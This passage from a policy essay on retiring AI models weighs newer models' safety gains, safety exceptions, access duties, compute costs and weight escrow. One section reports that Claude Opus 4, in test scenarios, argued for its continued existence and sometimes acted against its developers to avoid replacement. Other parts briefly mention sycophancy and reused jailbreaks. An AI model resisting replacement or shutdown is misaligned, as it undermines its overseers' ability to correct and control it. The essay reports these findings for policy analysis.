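| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Newer models better |
| Avoiding harmful advice or advice best left to professionals | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Newer models worse |
| Accuracy and suitable referrals | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Newer models slightly worse |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | Not significant |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | Not significant |

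Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In one script, a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In another, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot, and GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message. But GPT-4o was safer when an imaginary user with panic attacks asked for advice, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

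A model's bad advice can be as dangerous as its failure to recognize a crisis. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The safety ranking depends partly on how much each measure counts. In Keeman and Keeman's scoring, noticing a crisis counts for 30% of the total and giving safe advice counts for 20%. Swapping those two weights raises GPT-4o's total by 0.1 × (9.70 − 8.41), or about 0.13, to 9.20. GPT-5-mini's total barely changes, so the two models tie.

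No human clinician checked the study's automated scores, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The simulated users sent the same messages whatever the model replied, which real people would not do. The differences between models on the self-harm and panic scripts are based on five runs each and do not meet the stricter statistical threshold the study set for comparing pairs of models, though the overall results for crises and advice do.

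OpenAI's clinicians and this study both suggest that newer models respond better to people in danger. That is probably the most important improvement for the users people worry about most, although the newer models that Keeman and Keeman tested were also less cautious about advice.

### Does newer mean safer?

Newer models are often safer on problems that their provider has worked on. OpenAI's August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 27% of hard mental health conversations, while the October version did so in 93%. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 51% to 98%. The improvement looks larger than it was because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Even so, much of it came from seven weeks of updates to GPT-5 after it had already replaced GPT-4o.

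The October version scored better in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content. In the other, extremism, acceptable answers fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of short factual questions, its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These last two changes are small and could be due to chance, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows that an update can make a model much worse.

An older model can also be less dangerous because it is less capable. In their lawsuits against OpenAI, states raise concerns about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, committing computer crimes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-4o would probably be much less able to commit such crimes. Suppose a successor misbehaves half as often as the old model but does ten times as much damage each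 time. Its expected harm is then five times as great (0.5 × 10).

Providers and customers also know an old model's faults better than a new one's, because millions of people have used it. A clinic might know that its model misses indirect references to suicide and have staff check conversations for them. But attackers also learn an old model's faults, and they can reuse jailbreaks that worked before.

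"A safer model is available" is too vague a reason to retire an older one. A regulator should ask which harms the newer model reduces, for whom, and whether it increases any others.

### How far can filters protect an old model?

Safeguards around an old model can make up for some of its faults. OpenAI blocks some answers that break its rules and, as #keep4o users noticed, sends some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's Nick Turley explained that the switch is temporary and applies to individual messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). A GPT-4o user could therefore get a newer model's answer to one message and return to GPT-4o for the next.

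A hypothetical example shows how much it could help to send crisis messages to a newer model. Suppose users send 1,000 messages in a crisis, and the old model mishandles 20% of them while the new one mishandles 10%. The old model alone would mishandle 200 messages, and the new model alone would mishandle 100. If the system recognises 90% of the messages and sends them to the new model, the new model would mishandle 90 and the old one 20, for a total of 110.

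Real systems would probably do worse, because the messages a detector misses are likely to be subtle ones that the old model misses too. OpenAI has said that its detectors sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, and that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. People attached to a chatbot may have especially long conversations.

Sycophancy is harder to filter than instructions for self-harm because a model may agree with someone a little too readily for months without giving a single answer that a filter would block. Switching to another model during emotional conversations also takes away the old one where many #keep4o protesters wanted it. OpenAI's switching system is part of ChatGPT, so a company using an old model through the API may need to build its own.

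### Could retirement itself make models less safe?

Anthropic gives a safety reason for retiring models carefully. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other options, it sometimes acted against its developers' intentions, which Anthropic calls misaligned behavior. Anthropic hopes that treating retired models with more care will give later models less reason to resist.

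This argument supports preserving a model's weights more than keeping the model on sale. Serving a model for another two years only postpones its retirement, whereas preserving the weights would let the company run it again. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement and included a request for more support for users who valued particular models.

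The evidence comes from artificial scenarios, and it is uncertain whether making such promises to a model changes how it behaves. They require little enough of a provider to be worth trying. A provider should make them to all its models in advance, because a concession to one model that resisted could encourage the resistance it was meant to prevent.

### When users defend an unsafe model

Users can keep a model in service by resisting its retirement, even if the model itself does not resist. Naito argues that users' attachment makes later safety changes politically or commercially difficult, and that providers may keep older models longer than they otherwise would to avoid a backlash. He studied 150 posts from two days of protest, which show how users reacted but not how providers decide.

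OpenAI's decisions fit his argument better. It restored GPT-4o within days of the August 2025 protests and kept it in ChatGPT for another six months, while telling the public that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better. OpenAI added safeguards and may have had other reasons for delaying the model's retirement, but users' demands clearly influenced its decision to restore it.

Training that rewards answers people like can produce a flattering model, and some of the people it flatters may then campaign to keep it, even if the model never intended this. Their preferences still deserve weight, and many of those who protested GPT-4o's retirement had practical reasons for wanting it, but the number of protesters is not evidence that a model is safe.

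Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release and letting the old and new models overlap briefly. A notice period set in advance would provide that overlap and let a provider point to a fixed end date when users ask for more time.

### When the law can require a provider to stop

A duty to keep serving a model must not conflict with laws that require a provider to stop. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the provider if it refuses.

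Article 24 of China's Interim Measures on companion services provides for suspension, and the Measures' notice rule allows for closures that a provider cannot announce in advance.

These powers mainly deal with breaches of the law or serious risks that a regulator has identified. A provider may discover a danger first, so it also needs permission to act on its own.

### A safety exception that is hard to abuse

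A provider could abuse a safety exception because almost every new model beats its predecessor on some safety test. If that were enough, the exception would cover nearly every retirement. A provider should be able to skip the notice period without penalty only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has specific evidence, such as test results or reports of injuries, that the model creates a serious risk of death, severe injury, major crime or comparable harm.
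2. The evidence is new, or shows that the risk is worse than the provider previously had reason to believe.
3. Filters, limits on certain uses or a return to an earlier version would not reduce the risk enough in time.
4. The provider withdraws the model wherever the same risk exists, including from business customers.

Because the provider can withdraw the model before giving its reasons, it should preserve the weights and its test results until the regulator has finished its review. Otherwise nobody could check the provider's claims. The public summary could omit details that would help attackers.

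Even if a provider could have warned customers earlier, the law should let it withdraw a dangerous model, but require it to compensate them for the notice they lost. Any fine for a false safety claim should exceed what the provider saved. If serving the model costs $1 million a month and the provider skips four months of notice, it saves $4 million, so a $2 million fine would still leave it $2 million better off.

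Here is how the test might apply to four cases:

| Case | Would the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reverses the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 | Probably. The evidence was new, and changing the model's instructions had solved only part of the problem |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Not for the reasons it gave, which were low use and a wish to focus on other models |
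| Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 after a US export-control order in June 2026 | Yes, under a separate clause for government orders |
| A new jailbreak makes an old model give usable instructions for a weapon, and filters cannot stop it | Yes, if the provider withdraws the model from everyone who could exploit it |

The GPT-4o removal would be a harder case if OpenAI had cited safety. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had called the model "insufficiently aligned" on X three months before the removal. But OpenAI had published its clinicians' comparison in October 2025, and it kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers until February and kept it in the API after that. To use the exception, OpenAI would have needed newer evidence and a good reason to think that the danger was limited to ChatGPT.

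## Should providers be made to keep old models available?

Most retirements would not qualify for a safety exception, because providers usually withdraw models to free up chips or simplify what they sell. Requiring providers to keep old models available would override some of those business decisions. It would give the #keep4o protesters more of what they asked for than longer notice would, but it would also cost providers more. The extra cost would depend on the form of the requirement.

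### Five forms of access duty

| Form | What the provider would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum service life | Keep every model running for a set time after launch | Treats popular and unused models alike |
| Paid legacy tier | Offer the old model at a price that covers its costs | The price per user rises as users leave |
| Critical or research access | Serve only users who show a particular need | Someone must decide who qualifies |
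| Licence to another host | Let another company run the model | Another company must hold the weights |
| Approval before withdrawal | Keep the model running until a regulator agrees to its retirement | The regulator must judge whether replacements are adequate |

The law could set a minimum service life for models, rather than letting each provider choose a retirement date and state it at the time of sale. A one-year minimum would have changed little for mainstream models such as Claude Opus 4, which lasted 13 months, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which lasted 18. It would have helped users of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google replaced after eight weeks. A two-year minimum would have kept all three available longer.

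A paid tier would need some price control, or a provider could comply by offering GPT-4o for $10,000 a month. A regulator could limit the price to the provider's costs plus a reasonable profit, but would then have to check costs that only the provider knows.

### What an idle model costs

A model can answer quickly only if its weights are already in the memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use, holds 80 gigabytes. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least seven of these chips. They usually come in servers of eight, and the spare memory holds the conversations in progress. The model occupies all eight chips whether it gets a thousand requests a minute or none.

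OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so any estimate of the cost is only an illustration. Suppose a provider keeps two copies of an old model, so that one can take over if the other fails. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page on which the research firm also publishes chip prices, put the rental price of an H100 at $2.82 an hour in November 2026. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the cost is:

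2 copies × 8 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.82 = about $395,000 a year

An annual bill of $395,000 comes to $39.50 for each of 10,000 users, or about $3.30 a month. Split among 100 users, it is $3,950 each. At $20 a month, about 1,650 subscribers would cover it.

The estimate excludes the cost of engineers to keep the old software working as chips and security requirements change, staff to monitor the model for misuse, and the extra copies it would need at busy times. It also excludes the profit the provider could have made by using the chips for a newer model. But a provider that owns its chips or rents them for longer may pay less. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, the bill would be about $329,000.

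Serving users who could wait would cost much less. A provider could store the weights on ordinary disks and load one copy at fixed times. Running eight chips for 40 hours a week would cost about $47,000 a year at the same $2.82 per chip-hour. Scheduled hours might suit a scientist repeating an experiment, but they would be useless for a shop's customer-service chatbot and frustrating for someone who talks to a companion every night.

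### What companies already offer

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the Claude app kept access after the retirement, and developers could apply for API access, which the company said it intended to grant "liberally". Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because many users and researchers liked the model's character.

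Paying users kept access to Opus 3 after its retirement, so a major provider can evidently keep at least one old model available. But Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, and its announcement sets no minimum period for Opus 3. Its reasons also went beyond users' interests. Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status, and it gave Opus 3 a newsletter for weekly essays after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. A consumer law, however, would have to justify continued access by users' needs.

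OpenAI tends to keep models in the API after removing them from ChatGPT. By January 2027, this will have given developers eleven more months with GPT-4o. Developers using `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the version tuned for chat, got a transition period of only about three months, according to VentureBeat.

Cloud companies sometimes keep a model longer than its maker does. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the dates for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models:

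| Model | Retired by Anthropic | Last date on Bedrock | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | 28 Oct 2025 | 13 Nov 2026, in three Asian regions | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2026 | 8 Jan 2027 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Nov 2026 | 8 Apr 2027 | 4 months |

Amazon already runs something like a paid legacy tier for these models. After at least three months' warning, a model enters "public extended access", during which its maker may raise the price. New customers can't join, and existing ones may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a personal blog, gives the extended price of Claude Sonnet 3.5 as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text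 providers bill by). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the official price page, lists the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 at half that, $3 and $15. Businesses can therefore pay for more time, but the higher price encourages them to leave.

Amazon has since made its terms less generous. It promised to keep any model launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026 available for at least 12 months. For models launched since then, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to a page for each model, which may state an earliest end date and lists a notice period of either six months or 45 days. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, has no minimum life on Bedrock. Under both the old and new terms, customers may arrange privately with a model's maker for access after the end date.

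Microsoft says it does not extend retirement dates, but it makes a partial exception for fine-tuned models. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on its service can use the result until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI shuts down the versions on its own service. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) says that hundreds of customers had used such models. These customers would find it hardest to switch models, and there were apparently enough of them to be worth serving.

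Providers seem to keep old models available longer mainly for business customers who are willing to pay. The main exception is Opus 3, which Anthropic has kept available out of goodwill.

### When utilities need permission to stop

Some American companies need a regulator's permission before they stop serving customers. Under section 214(a) of the Communications Act, a telephone carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" a service without authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission, as the FCC (2025) explains in a proposal to relax its rules. The requirement is meant to avoid leaving areas without essential services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders* (2026).

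The FCC normally says yes. It refuses if customers could not get the service or a reasonable substitute from another carrier, or if the withdrawal would otherwise harm the public. To judge this it weighs five factors, which the FCC's *Technology Transitions, Policies and Rules Governing Retirement of Copper Loops* lists in a rule from 2016:

1. how much it would cost the carrier to continue
2. whether people need this kind of service at all
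3. whether they need these particular lines or equipment
4. how much more customers would pay for a substitute
5. whether adequate substitutes exist and customers can get them.

Gas companies face a stricter rule. Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act of 1938 forbids them to abandon a service until the federal regulator has held a hearing and found either that the gas supply has run too low to justify continuing or that "public convenience or necessity" permits the company to stop.

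This duty can outlast the contract that created it. In *California v. Southland Royalty* (1978), Texas landowners had leased their gas rights to Gulf Oil for fifty years, and Gulf had sold some of the gas to other states. When the lease ended, the landowners wanted to sell the gas inside Texas for a higher price. The Supreme Court held that they first needed permission to abandon the interstate service, even though Gulf had started it.

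Monopoly and necessity justify requiring gas companies to keep serving their customers. A household usually has one gas pipe and cannot easily heat its home without it. The company often has an exclusive territory, and a regulator sets prices that let it earn a fair return even if some customers cost more to serve than they pay. AI providers have no exclusive territories or regulated returns, and their customers can choose among several competitors.

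A monopoly matters to utility law when customers can't get an adequate substitute. Users might call OpenAI a monopoly because nobody else can supply GPT-4o, but every company is the only maker of its own brand, and people could get adequate substitutes for most of what they did with GPT-4o. Users have a better argument in the cost of switching, which can bind a business to one provider almost as firmly as a pipe binds a household to its water company. Even then, the provider's newest model is usually easier to switch to than a competitor's.

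Telephone law also protects the service more than the technology. Carriers want to replace old copper lines because they are expensive to maintain, and AI companies give a similar reason for retiring models. In March 2026, the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) made it easier to replace these lines. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026), carriers may now stop offering some copper-based services to new customers without asking permission, but must still apply before ending those services for everyone.

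A carrier's application to withdraw a service can also succeed without a decision. In a notice about several applications, the FCC (2026) said that it would treat each as approved on 26 September, the 31st day after publication, unless it told the carrier otherwise. PolicyRisk's *FCC Calls for Input on Streamlining Network Improvement Paperwork* reports that this period now applies to all such applications. When it adopted its March order, the FCC (2026) added that once it has approved a withdrawal, federal law can override state rules that force carriers to maintain "near-obsolete services" for a shrinking number of subscribers. AI users who want a similar approval system would be asking for one that the FCC is now loosening.

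Not everyone thinks the FCC should loosen its rules on retiring old phone services. In comments on the proposal, the consumer group Public Knowledge (2025) argued that none of the specific alternatives under discussion was a reasonable replacement for the old service. People can test whether a new phone line reaches the emergency services, but a regulator would have no comparable test for whether GPT-5 adequately replaced GPT-4o's warmth.

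### Would any AI model qualify?

The FCC's factors give different results for a general assistant and a specialised tool. The second column below describes a hypothetical hospital system that reads scans, runs on one model snapshot, and has no approved replacement yet.

| Factor | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | The hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of continuing | Moderate per user while many people use it | High per user, but hospitals could pay |
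| General need for the service | Considerable, but ChatGPT continues | High |
| Need for this particular model | Strong for some users, weak for most | High until a replacement has approval |
| Higher charges for alternatives | None within the same subscription | The cost of testing and approval |
| Adequate alternatives | Yes for most tasks, no for its manner | Not yet |

GPT-4o would probably fail the test. The hospital system might pass it for a year or so, until its maker had tested a new version. But a hospital can anticipate this problem and should ask for a guaranteed lifespan or a transition period before it buys, as European banks must for their critical systems. The law would mainly help hospitals that didn't ask or were too small to bargain.

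Requiring providers to get approval before withdrawing a model looks like the wrong rule for AI models in general. A regulator would have to hear dozens of cases a year and approve nearly all of them. Providers would keep paying for the old models while it decided.

### Chips, new models and small firms

Opponents say that keeping old models available would take chips from better models. Chips were scarce in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that every type was sold out for short-notice rental, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. The shortage may be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November.

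Users can reply that keeping old models available would take few chips. Suppose a provider releases six models a year and must keep each for five years after withdrawing it. It would eventually have 30 old models. Running two copies of each, at eight chips per copy, would take 480 chips, or about 0.1% of the chips at a company with 500,000. Old models can also run on older chips that are less useful for new models.

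That figure is unreliable for popular models, however. Several hundred thousand people may still have been using GPT-4o each day when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, and two copies could not have served them all. Those users would also have brought in subscription fees, so the provider's loss would be how much more it could earn by using the same chips for a new model.

A duty to keep old models available could also discourage providers from releasing new ones. An AI company might keep an experimental model to itself, for example. Gas producers once faced a similar duty. Those that sold gas across state lines could not freely stop, which gave them one more reason to sell new gas within their own states. The duty contributed to the interstate shortages of the 1970s, though federal price limits contributed more, and Congress had removed both for gas producers by 1993.

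Many customers would reply that they'd prefer fewer models that last longer. A duty might also push providers to find cheaper ways of running models that few people use, which Anthropic already says it wants to do. Both replies give some support to a one-year minimum for generally available models, because most of those models last that long anyway, but they give much less support to a five-year minimum.

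Small firms would find any such duty hardest to meet. A start-up with 500 chips and six old models would have to set aside 96 chips, or 19% of its capacity, to provide a service that would use almost none of a large company's capacity. Large companies could then advertise stability that new competitors could not match. Users can fairly ask for an exemption for small firms, or for permission to let a larger host run the old models. But an exemption would leave start-ups' users unprotected, even though start-ups are more likely to close and stop offering their models.

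A paid legacy tier would also weaken competition slightly. Customers seldom reconsider their provider except when they are forced off a model, and a legacy tier would let them keep the old one. The effect would be small because so few customers switch providers even when their model is retired.

### Could a provider object under the US Constitution?

An American provider might argue that requiring it to keep an old model available takes its property without compensation. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission* (1920), Louisiana had ordered a lumber company to keep running a railway that lost money. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not make the company pay for the railway out of its lumber profits. An AI provider could make the same argument if it could keep an old model running only by using the profits from a new one.

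Users could cite *Broad River Power v. South Carolina* (1930), in which the Court let the state require an electricity company to keep running streetcars at a loss. The state's courts had treated the streetcars and the profitable power business as parts of one franchise. People could disagree about whether ChatGPT's models are one business or several, but OpenAI has no public franchise, so the older case seems closer. A paid tier would largely avoid the problem because the provider could recover its costs. A law would also be easier to defend if it covered only models released after it passed, since providers could account for the duty when setting their prices.

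The other objection concerns free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to show. A provider could argue that it also expresses itself through a model's manner and values, and that requiring it to keep offering an outdated model is therefore compelled speech. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

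Users would reply that an access duty applies regardless of a model's output, and that the provider chose to sell the model. The Supreme Court accepted a somewhat similar argument in 1997, when it upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. A provider that now considers its old model harmful would have a stronger objection, but a safety exception should already cover the worst cases.

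### Access for people who can't move yet

The narrowest duty would cover only the people with the strongest claim, such as a patient in the middle of treatment. They could keep access to the old model for up to a year, or less if the provider supplied what the replacement lacked. Supplying it would often be cheaper than running the old model. For example, the subscriber who relied on ChatGPT's Standard Voice mode needed custom actions to work by voice, and OpenAI could have added that to the newer mode.

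Payment is a problem because so few people would qualify. If 100 users covered the cost of two copies, each would owe $3,950 a year, which would exclude many of the people the rule was meant to help. The provider could charge them its normal price and absorb the rest, as long as a regulator limited how many models the duty covered at once. Businesses with critical systems could pay the full cost.

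Researchers need access for longer but can manage with fewer hours a week. If 50 teams shared one copy for 40 hours a week, each would pay about $940 a year, which many research grants could cover. The provider would have to keep the snapshot and its settings unchanged, and tell researchers about any change to the surrounding software that might affect results. It could also check who was using the model, so an old weakness would be less dangerous than in a public app. Few models would need this treatment, and Wolfrath and colleagues' count of the models named in biomedical papers could be a starting point for choosing them.

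## Would placing model weights in escrow help?

Researchers can pay for time on a retired model only if someone has kept its weights. At present, the provider decides whether to keep them. An escrow rule would require the provider to deposit a copy with an independent third party. Storing the copy costs very little, but it is harder to decide when to release it, who should receive it and who will pay to run it.

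### How software escrow works

Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves against the failure of a software supplier. A customer usually receives a program in a form that computers can run but programmers can't easily repair. If the supplier disappears, the customer needs the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. Escrow normally works like this:

1. The supplier deposits the source code and instructions with an escrow agent, and updates them when the program changes.
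2. The agent verifies the deposit. A simple check confirms that the files are complete, and a thorough one builds the program from them and runs it.
3. If a release event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, the customer asks the agent for the deposit. The agent tells the supplier, which has time to dispute the request.
4. The customer uses the code as its licence allows, usually to maintain the program for its own business but not to sell it.

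Some companies now sell escrow for AI. One of them, Codekeeper, suggests in *What is AI escrow* that customers negotiate an extra release event for when a provider withdraws or replaces a model. But the company that signs the agreement may not have the model. According to Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, users receive the deposited material and redeploy it themselves, "on the same model or another". A firm that built its product on GPT-4o can deposit its instructions and code, which would help its customers rebuild the product, but only OpenAI could deposit GPT-4o.

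### What an AI deposit would need

The weights alone are not enough to bring a model back.

| Item | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Runs the weights on chips | The weights are a very long list of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered fragments the model learned from | The model produces nonsense |
| System prompt and settings | Give the model its standing instructions | The model works but may behave differently |
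| Safety filters | Block or redirect dangerous requests and answers | Users get a less safe service than before |
| Hardware and software specifications | Tell a new host which chips and program versions to use | The model may not run, or may give different results |
| Tests with recorded results | Show how the original performed | Nobody can tell whether the restored model is the right one |

The deposit should also include each major version. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name, so a copy of the last version would be little help to someone studying the sycophantic version from April 2025. The deposit should exclude users' conversations and memories, since they are private and users can keep their own copies.

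The escrow agent should verify an AI deposit by running the model. Using eight H100 chips for five hours, at $2.82 per chip per hour, would cost about $113. The model's answers may differ slightly on different hardware, so the agent should check that test scores match within an agreed margin instead of expecting identical text. If the provider doesn't trust the agent's security, an auditor could watch the test in the provider's data centre and then seal the files.

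### Compulsory escrow for internet domains

The internet's domain-name system has had compulsory escrow for years. For each ending, such as .shop, a company called a registry keeps the master list of names. If it lost that list, websites and email addresses with that ending could stop working, so the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the system, requires registries to deposit their data in escrow.

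Under ICANN's standard contract, the *Registry Agreement* (2026), a registry must send an independent agent a full copy of its data every Sunday, and either a full copy or the latest changes each day from Monday to Saturday. The agent has 24 hours to check that each deposit is complete and report to ICANN. ICANN can demand the deposits if the registry goes bankrupt, stops operating normally or fails to make a valid full deposit for eight days from a Sunday. It can also demand them when the contract ends or a court or government agency orders their release. The agent must then supply them within 24 hours, and ICANN receives a permanent licence to use them to run the domain or transfer it to someone else.

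ICANN also needs someone to run the domain, so it has contracts with three emergency operators, in Canada, China and the UK. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists five essential functions that these operators keep running, including directing internet traffic to the right site. They don't take over extras that the failed registry sold, such as web hosting.

ICANN first used this scheme for an ordinary commercial domain in December 2017. A small company, Atgron, ran .wed, where engaged couples could register a name for about $50 a year but had to pay $30,000 to renew it after two years. The domain had about 40 names left when Atgron's contract with its technical supplier expired. Murphy (2017), in *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?*, reports that, according to several sources, someone deliberately switched off the service for looking up domain owners. ICANN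 can call in an emergency operator if that service is down for a day in any week, and Nominet, which runs .uk, took over .wed.

The rescue protected the existing names, but their owners couldn't renew them while it lasted. ICANN's *Next steps for the .WED generic top-level domain* (2021) announced a search for a permanent operator, with the aim of finishing that year. The plan had produced no result by mid-2024, according to *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*, a collection of industry news posts from Domain Incite. IANA, which keeps the official record of domain endings, still lists .wed under the emergency programme. A larger rescue followed in October 2023. The registry for .desi asked to give up its contract, and an emergency operator took over nearly 1,900 names, according to ICANN's *DESI to be placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator program* (2023).

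An AI scheme could copy ICANN's frequent checks, its short list of release events and its practice of choosing hosts in advance. Deposits would be simpler, because a snapshot's weights never change and the provider would deposit them only once. But a host would have to prepare for each AI model separately, because models need different software and amounts of hardware. Registries all do much the same job, so Nominet can take over any of them. ICANN also controls the central directory, so it can move a domain without its users having to do anything, but developers who use an AI model would probably have to point their software to a new host.

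Paying for the emergency service would be a bigger problem for AI than for domain names. ICANN used to require registries to provide a financial guarantee to cover an emergency operator's costs. In 2023 its board refused to exempt companies that run a domain for their own brand, because there would then be "no fund to draw from", as Domain Incite reported. The 2026 agreement drops the guarantee. ICANN may be able to pay for looking after a few dozen names itself. But running two copies of a large AI model could cost about $395,000 a year, so an AI scheme would need a guarantee.

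### When an American provider goes bankrupt

A company in bankruptcy in the United States can "reject" a contract, which means it stops performing its side. Customers who license software could then lose a product they depend on. Congress added Section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code to protect them. It lets a customer with a licence to intellectual property either treat the contract as ended and claim damages, or keep using the intellectual property.

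A customer who keeps the licence must continue paying for it and can't deduct what the bankrupt company owes them. *Bankruptcy of supplier*, part of the purchasing manual from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), explains that the customer also keeps its rights under a "supplementary" agreement, such as an escrow agreement. The manual therefore recommends linking the escrow agreement to the licence and giving the customer the right to use and repair the software from the start, even before it has the source code.

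The protection lasts only for the term of the contract, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021), so customers need a clear right to renew. It also doesn't require the bankrupt company to keep providing maintenance or other services, which is a serious gap for anyone who uses a hosted model.

Frost Brown Todd's legal guide *Maximizing Bankruptcy Protection in Software and SaaS Agreements* says that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor the leading cases settle whether contracts for hosted software count as licences. Another law firm's guide, Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, says that a licence to secret model weights probably qualifies but that a contract for "access services" may not. ChatGPT subscribers and most API customers buy access. Even if a court decided that they had a licence, the right to keep using a model wouldn't help them once its servers were off.

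Frost Brown Todd suggest writing the contract as a licence and having the escrow agent keep a duplicate of the service ready to run. The wording may not be enough, because Adams Drafting's *Licenses and Bankruptcy* points out that calling a contract a licence doesn't by itself bring it under section 365(n). The duplicate is a better safeguard, since the agent could run it without the bankrupt company. But keeping it ready at all times could cost as much as keeping the original model available.

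Courts have had little opportunity to settle these questions. The parent company of Builder.ai, a British-founded start-up that sold AI-assisted app development, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, but according to Baker Donelson, the case was mainly about alleged fraud. Until there are clearer rulings, it is risky for customers to make a bankruptcy filing the only release event, because American law often refuses to enforce clauses that take something from a company because it has filed. A clause that applies when the service has been down for three days, whatever the reason, would probably be safer.

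Section 365(n) also does nothing for customers when a solvent company retires a model.

### What Anthropic has promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers every model that the company puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic cited the risk that models will resist replacement, the value some users place on particular models, and what researchers can still learn from old ones. It also cited the possibility that models might have welfare of their own, which it called its most speculative reason.

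The promise is to preserve models, not to keep them accessible, although Claude Opus 3 remains available. In its retirement list, Anthropic adds only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that Anthropic's promise went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have made a similar public promise, though they may well keep their models' weights anyway. OpenAI, for example, still had GPT-4o's weights when it restored the model in August 2025.

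Preserving a model's weights costs so little that expense is a poor excuse for refusing. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a model of several terabytes, with spare copies, would cost about $10,000 over thirty years, or about $333 a year. Keeping two copies of a large model running might cost more than a thousand times as much.

But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. The same post proposes that a company register a digital fingerprint of each stored model and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. A company could cheat by registering a file full of zeros, so an auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. The post argues that this method is safer than escrow because it creates no extra copies.

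But if the company failed, earlier proof would not preserve the model. Whoever took over its affairs might sell the weights to a buyer with no interest in the promise, or stop paying for storage. Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over the duty if Anthropic closes. Escrow could do this, and a company should make the deposit while it is financially healthy. Baker Donelson notes that firms in financial trouble have often cut security staff and spending, so the last weeks before bankruptcy would be a bad time to start moving the weights.

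### When should an agent release a model?

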